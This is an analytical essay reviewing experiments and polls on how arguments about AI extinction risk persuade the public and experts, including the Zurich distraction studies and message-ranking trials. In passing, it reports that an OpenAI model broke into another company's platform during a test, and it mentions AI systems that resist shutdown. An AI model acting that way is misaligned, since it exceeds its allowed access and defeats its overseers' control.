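| Speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | Top group |
| Second species | AI dominates humans as humans dominate other animals | Middle group |
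| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems pursue goals that are bad for humans | Middle group |
| Inferiority | AI decides better than people do, so people hand over decisions until they lose control | Middle group |
| Black boxes | Developers don't understand how their AI systems work | Bottom group |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and big changes bring big risks | Bottom group |
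| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms everyone | Bottom group |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute to music production | Third from bottom |
| Expert opinion | Experts think the risk is substantial | Last |

Grace took the control argument's result as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. The wording of her ratings question may partly explain the result. It asked how compelling people found "this argument", and a short case that AI will contribute to music is quite compelling as a case about music, so someone could give it 4 out of 5 without thinking it had anything to do with extinction. In any case, the ratings differed little between arguments, with all eleven averaging between 2 and 3.

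The estimates are harder to explain. People may have trusted the introduction and raised their estimates because it said that the text was about a threat to humanity. Some may have guessed what the pollsters wanted, and others may have been unable to give the same number twice. All of these would also affect the estimates of people who read the real arguments, so the 1.3-point rise should be compared with the change among people who read about music. If the music readers' estimates rose by one point, the real arguments added only about 0.3 points.

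With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. If 20 percent of them moved up, that is 9 people, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The ranking in the table could easily change if Grace and Young ran the poll again. The control's rank is uncertain too. If all eleven texts had the same effect, the one about music would still finish in the bottom three 27 percent of the time.

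Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand did better than arguments about hostile new agents, which would be useful to know if it held up. The arguments that Grace and Young considered weakest also did roughly worst, so the ranking may not be entirely due to chance. These results are worth testing in a larger study, but they are too weak a basis for choosing what to tell a newcomer.

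Specialists don't seem to respond very differently to different arguments either, at least in a small sample. Field randomly assigned each AI professional in his survey one of four passages to read. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which deals mainly with other technologies, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, was the baseline because it didn't mention extinction or human-level AI.

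Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned, but chance could explain the change, and no passage raised concern clearly more than the others. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. As in the polls, arguments that people rated higher didn't change their minds detectably more.

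Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews and may defend them, but the sample is too small to show that. Only 87 of the 111 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Answers to most of the statements had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, so a comparison of final answers between two passages has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. An effect as large as that of Scott Alexander's essays would be about a quarter of a point on this scale. Comparing how much each person's answers changed would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to detect an effect of that size.

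The written comments suggest why some specialists weren't persuaded. One objected to extrapolating from a graph, saying that doing the same with Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller transistors, would predict impossibly small ones. Another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These readers wanted an answer to a particular objection, which a one-sided passage didn't include.

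### Why expert opinion may have come last

Campaigners often cite expert opinion to show that AI risk deserves attention, so Grace was surprised that this argument came last. The most likely explanation is that most people learned from it that experts were less worried than they were. According to the argument in the list, typical members of several expert groups put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. People in the polls had started with an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent.

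This could be anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. It was a mistake for people to move their estimates towards the wheel's number, because it had nothing to do with Africa.

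Moving towards an expert estimate may be sensible. Suppose someone starts at 24 percent and gives the experts' 5 percent the same weight as their own guess. Their new estimate is (24 + 5) ÷ 2, or 14.5 percent. Taking the experts seriously has made them less worried, but a pollster who counts only increases as persuasion would record a failure. Anchoring and reasonable deference would both produce this fall, and the polls can't distinguish between them.

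A commenter on the blog suggested a third explanation. People may have overstated their first estimate, since the world would look different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. The experts' figure then gave them an example of a more realistic answer. If any of these explanations is right, people who began below 5 percent should have tended to move up after reading the argument, and people who began above it should have tended to move down. The individual responses are public, so someone could check this, though with about 45 readers the answer might not be clear.

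A different figure might have changed the result. According to AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher in a large survey put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. A text that mentioned 10 percent would have been close to the median participant's starting point. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives "0.4% to 5%", which would presumably pull people lower. Each figure has some basis in expert opinion, so a speaker who quotes one is also choosing an anchor for the listeners' own estimates.

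The number is also hard to rate as a compelling or uncompelling argument. A reader of the AI Impacts blog pointed out that a 5 percent risk is an argument only that catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely. Two people could both agree with the experts, even if one finds 5 percent alarmingly high and the other finds it reassuringly low.

### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

Grace and Young collected estimates using a text box, a slider or buttons showing ranges. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading any argument. According to Young, this was because the buttons included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which made low answers look normal. People using a text box don't see these options, and someone who has never thought about the question may type 10 or 50 because those are familiar round numbers.

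The answer ranges that researchers choose can influence the result. Kestin and Soares's Harvard poll had one option below 5 percent, while Grace and Young's poll had two at 5 percent or lower, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Researchers also have to turn each range into a number. For the button answers, Grace used something close to the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. The range from 5 to 25 percent becomes √(5 × 25), or about 11 percent, whereas its midpoint is 15. Someone who moves from the 1–5 button to the 5–25 button then counts as rising by about 9 points, even if their estimate only rose from 4 to 6 percent.

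People who used sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place when you've forgotten the number. If these errors are equally likely to go either way, they shouldn't change the average much, but they add noise and inflate the share of people who seem to have changed their minds after reading an argument. Grace was more surprised that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with text boxes, since a small change of mind usually leaves a person's estimate within the same button's range.

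Wording also affects experts' answers. It changed the figures researchers gave for extinction, and Field notes that their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend on how the survey defines it. He gave his respondents a fixed definition: AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Grace and Young asked about "very advanced AI technology" and substantial disempowerment. One participant may have pictured a better chatbot and the loss of many jobs, while another may have pictured a machine that rules the world.

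### Why a reply to the objections matters

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether a speaker should mention objections. A one-sided message gives only the case for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also gives the main objections. Some two-sided messages answer the objections and others don't, and this difference is large enough to reverse the average effect.

O'Keefe (2002), *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, reports a meta-analysis in which messages that answered objections were more persuasive than one-sided ones (average correlation 0.08 across 42 studies). Messages that mentioned objections without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided ones (−0.05 across 65 studies). Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 messages.

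These effects are small. If two messages together persuade half of their audience, a correlation of 0.08 means the more persuasive message persuades 54 percent of the people who hear it and the other persuades 46 percent. A correlation of −0.05 means the message with unanswered objections persuades 47.5 percent and the one-sided message persuades 52.5 percent.

Averaging both kinds of two-sided message together hides the difference between them. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed all 107 results and found an overall correlation of −0.002, about what the two separate averages imply, since (42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) ÷ 107 is also close to zero. Their prediction interval, the range in which a similar new study's result would probably fall, ran from −0.28 to 0.27. So even if answering objections helps on average, a speaker can't be sure that it will help with a given subject and audience.

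The AI Impacts list is the less persuasive kind because it leaves its objections unanswered. People's estimates fell, as in the earlier research, but the fall looks much larger than usual. A simple comparison would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a typical effect of −0.05, and only 40 people saw the counterarguments. Clear results from such small samples often exaggerate the true effect. The AI Impacts arguments may also be unusually vulnerable to counterarguments, since the objections were sometimes nearly as long as the argument and neither came with much evidence. Of the 30 message choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, providing more evidence was one of only two whose prediction interval lay entirely above zero.

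A commenter suggested adding a reply after each counterargument. A good experiment would randomly assign newcomers to read the argument alone, the argument with objections, the argument with objections and replies, or the text about music. It would need about 600 people per group to detect a typical benefit of 0.08 from the replies. The Harvard event came closer to this format because Soares answered objections, but it had no group that heard the talk without the objections.

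Including objections seems to work better with some audiences than others. The lecture notes *Mass media effects* describe experiments on American soldiers during the Second World War in which one-sided messages worked better on men who already agreed, and two-sided messages worked better on men who initially disagreed or were better at analysing the ideas. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022) reports three studies, with 963 participants, in which people with strong attitudes were more open to a message that acknowledged their side. Being open to a message isn't the same as agreeing with it, but it may determine whether a sceptic keeps listening.

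Many newcomers to AI risk have no firm position for a speaker to acknowledge, so this benefit may be smaller for them. But if an engineer has never heard the argument and is sure that AI is only a tool, leaving out that objection could hurt the speaker's case more than raising it.

### Hearing an objection before an opponent makes it

Another reason for newcomers to hear objections early is that they will probably hear them later from someone else. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory, which holds that hearing a weakened form of an opposing argument, usually with a reply, can build resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds resistance to disease. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* explains that people must first recognise that their position is open to attack, which gives them a reason to prepare a defence.

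The closest parallel to AI risk is a trial of messages about an unfamiliar vaccine. In *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines*, Okuno, Arai and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,184 people in Japan in December 2020. About 400 read about a vaccine against a fictitious new disease. One group read only about its benefits, a second also read that 15 to 30 percent of recipients had side effects, and a third read in addition that most side effects were mild and passed within days. Everyone then read an attack message with further information about side effects.

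After the attack message, willingness to have the vaccine fell among people who had read only about its benefits. It rose in both other groups, including the one that had read about the side effects without any reassurance. An unanswered objection therefore seems to have helped here, whereas it apparently hurt in the AI Impacts polls. The timing of the question may explain the difference. Grace and Young asked for the second estimate immediately after people first read the objections. Okuno and colleagues also asked after a later attack, when the side effects were news only to the group that had read just about the benefits.

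If that is right, a speaker who leaves out the objections may look more persuasive at the end of a talk but less persuasive a week later. No AI study has tested this. The vaccine trial is limited evidence for it because participants answered all the questions in one session, the disease was imaginary, and the objection was much milder than the claim that an argument rests on a bad analogy. Oddly, a warning about side effects also made some people keener on the vaccine. The official wording of the attack message may have reassured people who had expected worse.

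Studies of inoculation on other topics have had mixed results. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes an experiment in which people learned that scientists agree on human-caused climate change and then saw a false claim that scientists disagree. Warning people before they saw the false claim preserved most of the first message's effect, for both Democrats and Republicans. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) also report a benefit in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*. But Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found only limited effects when they tested inoculation against emotional manipulation in a social media feed, where people have to apply the lesson without prompting. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about a widely cited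 review of the field in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

Most inoculation research tries to protect people from falsehoods, but many objections to AI risk are reasonable arguments made by informed people. A speaker who presents only weak versions of these objections and quickly rebuts them might also make newcomers resistant to the strong versions. That resistance would count as success in an inoculation experiment even if the objections were correct.

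## Extinction headlines against headlines on present harms: the Zurich experiments

Some critics of extinction messages worry that newcomers who believe them will care less about present harms, such as biased hiring programs or faked videos. This is the distraction hypothesis. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested it on 10,800 people in 2024 and found no consistent sign of it. But they tested only one version of the hypothesis, and many of the critics hold a different one.

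### Why extinction talk might distract

The argument that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms became common in mid-2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nature's June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial added that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

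*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, gives a reason that, unlike the previous two, depends on what ordinary readers feel. It argues that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current problems, made by people who agree on little else. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the extinction story as a diversion created by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at one such company, Meta, also wanted people to give current problems their full attention.

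The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, replied that fraud, deepfakes and AI-made images of child abuse needed laws now, and that extinction claims could obscure these harms even if nobody intended it. He also thought such stories misplace the blame. News reports said an OpenAI model had "gone rogue" when it broke into another company's platform during a test, although OpenAI had switched off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that a decade of doom talk had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

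The Zurich experiments tested whether readers worry less about present harms. An experiment on readers can also test whether they blame the machine instead of its makers, but it can't easily test effects on funding, laws or company profits.

### Three experiments with headlines

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

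Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that a difference in tone wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the subject.

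Everyone then rated statements about extinction risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, participants rated "capability", meaning how likely it was that AI would cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that participants might have confused how likely a problem was with how bad it would be. So in Study 2, participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

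If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should give present harms lower ratings than the control group does. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on each rating:

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause extinction risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
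| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

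The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would be expected to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this and are therefore a better basis for judging the results.

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6 to 7 percent of its range. Scott Alexander's essays, which are far longer, produced a similar rise. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only about 3 percent of the range, and after adjustment it could be due to chance.

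The extinction headlines raised the rating in six of the table's seven rows on present harms. The rise was clear in Study 1, but in Study 3 it was smaller and no longer significant after adjustment. The data are therefore compatible with a small rise in worry about present harms or with no change.

### The fall in Study 2

The exception is the perceived impact of present harms, which fell by 0.42 points, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the 0.05 threshold, but the evidence is about as strong as it would be at 0.049. Without a further study, the fall would have been a fair reason to suspect some distraction.

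Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a rise of 0.11. The p-value of 0.45 puts this estimate about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.145. The 95 percent range is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The same calculation gives about −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood and −0.1 to +0.4 for capability on the ten-point scale. These results don't rule out a fall of a tenth of a point, but on all three measures they are hard to reconcile with a fall much larger than a fifth.

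The two estimates for impact differ by 0.53, more than chance alone would usually produce. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen present harm instead of all of them. Either change might have contributed to the gap. The fall was also the most striking of many results, and such results tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.15, less than 2 percent of the scale.

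Even in Study 2, people who read the extinction headlines tended to rate present harms as more likely, though that result is weak. Someone who thinks job losses are less serious but more likely may not have become less concerned about them.

Hoes and Gilardi's title says flatly that extinction narratives "do not distract". The data better support Hoes's more cautious statement in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

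In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and thought present harms were more likely. Similarly, extinction ranked last among the themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a message-testing study by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025). But people rated the impact of extinction risks about the same as that of present harms, which is strange if they took the question literally, since human extinction would be far worse than a biased algorithm. The scale probably can't capture the difference, because someone who has rated job losses an 8 can rate extinction at most two points higher.

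### Concern, attention and priorities

The distraction hypothesis is about attention, but Hoes and Gilardi drew everyone's attention to present harms by asking about them, even when participants had just read five headlines about extinction. These readers might still rate misinformation as a serious problem when asked, but never think of it otherwise. An open question such as "What worries you most about AI?", asked before any of the ratings, would come closer to testing what the critics fear.

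Participants also don't have to trade one concern off against another when they rate them. They can give everything a 10, but a voter with one letter to write has to choose a subject. Suppose someone rates present harms at 8 and extinction at 4, and divides their time in the same proportion. Present harms get 8 ÷ 12, or 67 percent, of that time. If headlines then raise the extinction rating to 6 and leave the other at 8, the share for present harms falls to 8 ÷ 14, or 57 percent, even though the person is as concerned about them as before.

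There is a hint of this in the Zurich figures. In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised the capability rating by 0.28 for extinction and 0.18 for present harms, so the gap between the two narrowed by 0.10. In Study 3 it narrowed by 0.13 on the same scale. Both changes are small and could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings, though they also collected rankings in the first two studies and asked people to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those measures would be better evidence of people's priorities.

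Each person saw only one kind of headline, so the experiments compare content and can't show whether an audience should hear about extinction or present harms first. It is quite possible, though untested here, that extinction headlines do no harm on their own but make a later message about bias seem trivial, or that headlines on present harms make a later extinction message more believable.

Participants also read only five headlines, while critics worry about years of coverage. By 2024, participants had already lived through a year of that coverage. If it had distracted them from present harms, it would have affected the control group too, and five more headlines might have added little.

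Opinion polls cover longer exposure but isolate its effect much less well. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. In late September 2026, after Coxon's warning and the publicity about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

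People's view of AI in everyday life did not improve between March and September, as it might have if extinction talk had crowded out other worries. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. However, new job losses or scams during those months could have hidden a distraction effect. Respondents who chose "people using AI to harm humanity" may also have been thinking of a future threat, such as an engineered virus, rather than a present harm.

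### A longer article about everyday risks

An experiment published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025 used longer texts than headlines. In May 2024, researchers surveyed Americans matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group (1,330 people) read nothing else. A second group (829) also read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education, and a third (877) read a 405-word article on its risks in the same areas. On education, for example, the benefits article promised personalised teaching, while the risks article warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

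All of the outcomes used seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No clear effect | +0.31 |
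| Science solves problems rather than creating new ones | No clear effect | −0.22 |

The identical figures in the second and third rows appear in the published article. They may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The risks article had the larger effect on every outcome. It shifted beliefs about AI's impact by 0.80 points, which is about 13 percent of the scale and roughly twice the largest effect in the Zurich experiments. The article's length may explain some of this, and so may the questions, which were about the same areas the article had just covered. Its effect on views about regulation was much smaller, about 4 percent of the scale.

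The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The people left in the other two groups were therefore probably more attentive than the average participant, which could make both articles look more effective than they would be with the public.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) had earlier found very little effect with shorter texts in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They used single sentences, and the negative one warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55 percent among people who read it, 58 percent among those who read no such sentence, and 59 percent among those who read a positive one. The two experiments don't show that present harms persuade better than extinction, because the texts differed greatly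 in length and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys.

The *Science Communication* result bears less directly on the distraction hypothesis. In that study, an article about AI's risks also made people slightly less confident in science generally. Worry seems to have spread from one subject to a related one, as it may have in Study 1 in Zurich, where extinction headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. Neither result would be expected if people had a fixed amount of worry to divide between subjects.

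### Money, laws and the press

Critics can accept all of this and still believe that extinction talk distracts from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the Zurich experiments weigh against the idea that such talk distracts individuals, but leave open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a foundation's staff could care about bias as much as ever and still fund work on extinction because their trustees now ask about it.

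Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make the best case that this kind of distraction happens. They work for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates harm from automated systems. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but object to who gets money and access. They point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also paid for a fellow in the office of the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

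Loi and colleagues also explain why work on the two kinds of harm might conflict. Some people who worry about extinction multiply its probability by the number of lives at stake, including those of future generations. Suppose a project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves 8,000 lives on average, and a health programme certain to save 50,000 is the better choice. If a trillion future people count too, the project saves about a million. No present harm can outweigh numbers this large, so Loi and colleagues think the method is designed to override concerns about present harms.

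This is a strong objection to that method, but many people who fear extinction don't rely on the method. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. With 8 billion people alive today, a 10 percent chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths among them. People who believe that figure will give extinction priority under almost any way of counting, and a discussion of distraction won't persuade those who find it absurd.

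A large sum spent on safety also doesn't show diversion unless some of it would otherwise have gone to present harms. Some funding for present harms grew over the same period. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years. One grant can't settle whether money was diverted, and the group might have received even more without the statement.

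Swoboda and colleagues, working as philosophers, reconstructed the distraction argument as a claim that extinction talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

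They found most of the links unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose about eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives had influence before anyone talked about extinction, and those in tobacco and energy used theirs to play risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

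The reconstruction makes the critics' case harder to prove than it needs to be, because a critic could be wrong about three of the effects and still be right about the fourth. The laws also show only that politicians hadn't forgotten present harms, not that they gave them as much attention as they otherwise would have. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account quite well, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than lost habitats. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has a stake in the answer, much as AlgorithmWatch does.

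Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and critic of AI hype, was a well-known proponent of the view that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. When the Zurich results appeared, he said that he had been wrong and had realized it more than a year earlier. He thought the fear about advocacy groups had proved as mistaken as the one about individuals, because campaigners on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's work.

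Another reply is to accept that attention is limited and ask how to divide it. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, criticised Nature's editors for ignoring the basic safety rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can disregard it. He suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard, a critic could justify setting extinction aside only if they were extraordinarily confident that it won't happen. Price saw no need to choose between present and future harms, since the same institutions would have to regulate both.

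Price's rule is a good answer to an editorial that tells people to stop talking about extinction, but it doesn't show that such talk has no downsides. Applied without limit, the rule would always give priority to a large enough imagined disaster, which is the result Loi and colleagues object to. Price acknowledged this problem but thought it irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

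Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. These are easier to see in particular measures than in public debate as a whole. Removing biased and abusive material from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination, but it may do almost nothing about a system that resists shutdown. Other measures, such as independent testing before release, could help with both problems. Even if the public were concerned about both kinds of harm, a regulator with ten inspectors would have to decide how many should test for each.

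## Which harms people act on: the 2025 message ranking and the 2026 British trial

People can think extinction and job loss are equally serious and still do nothing about either. Two studies looked for the harms most likely to make people sign petitions and write to their representatives, as campaigners for new AI laws need them to do. Extinction came last in both. Americans who compared short messages in 2025 found those about jobs the most compelling, but in a British trial in 2026, environmental damage came well ahead of jobs.

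### Eighteen messages, four at a time

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 MaxDiff questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by contacting a representative, but respondents only compared messages and had no petition to sign.

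The simplest MaxDiff score for a message is the number of times people picked it as most compelling minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, all divided by the number of times it appeared. The 1,063 respondents answered 15,945 questions and saw four messages in each, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,543 times. Suppose people picked one of the jobs messages as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 600 times (both figures are invented). Its score would be (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,543, or +0.17. If everyone had picked at random, each message would have been picked about 886 times as most compelling and about 886 times as least compelling, so its score would have been about zero.

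Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores must average about zero. As in any MaxDiff survey, a low score for extinction shows only its appeal relative to the other messages, not backlash or how many people it would persuade or move to act. If less appealing messages had replaced the ones about jobs, the extinction message would have scored higher with the same wording.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People picked the messages on inequality, mental health and extinction as least compelling more often than as most compelling, and extinction did worst of all.

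With so many answers, chance has little effect on a message's score, perhaps 0.02 or a bit more either way. A bigger problem is that only three messages represent each theme. One mental health message described an AI that "was a good therapist" until it made the user doubt what was real. The theme scored low entirely because of that message, since the other two averaged zero. Poor wording could also have lowered extinction's score. A fairer test would use a dozen extinction messages by several writers, including some who think extinction is the right thing to talk about.

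Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups but ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the statement in the paper's abstract that it was the weakest "across all demographics" is too strong. Messages about jobs and children did best with people over 65 who had adult children, those about inequality with people aged 25 to 34, and those about weapons mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

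Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation (which tries to involve the public in AI policy), Blue State (a campaign agency) and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank). They say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, and they want governments to regulate catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious wish to see extinction messages fail. But they were also defending a strategy of building public pressure through everyday harms. Their paper gives psychological reasons to expect extinction messages to fail, such as people's reluctance to think about death, and then presents the survey as "validation". Researchers who expect a message to fail may unintentionally write a weaker version of it.

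Trippenbach and colleagues' other evidence about behaviour comes from Google search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the major extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers accept that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting involvement. A wave of news about a teenager's death is also very different from a one-line message about children, so the rise in searches doesn't show that the message would have a similar effect.

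### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, describes the Lab's preregistered trial of March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read randomly assigned texts about AI harms. The Lab then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition calling for AI regulation.

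The post is a second-hand account, and its author isn't always careful with sources. The author credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that a story needs a hero and a victim, which isn't one of the barriers they propose. The author also cites the Seismic Foundation for the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, describe that concern as steady at around 60 percent.

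The post also doesn't explain the index. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab gave the most mobilising harm 100 and scaled the others to match. In that case the scores show how the harms compare but not how much difference any of them made. Suppose that zero means no more willingness to act than among people who read about no harm at all, and that the same ratios hold for signing a petition. The same index scores could then come from very different results:

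| Harm | Index score | Extra signatures per 100 readers, if the environmental text adds 10 | Extra signatures per 100 readers, if it adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Jobs | 58 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Relationships | 38 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 14 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

In the first case, a campaigner who warned about extinction instead of environmental harm would lose almost nine signatures per 100 readers. In the second, the campaigner would lose fewer than two, which other considerations could easily outweigh.

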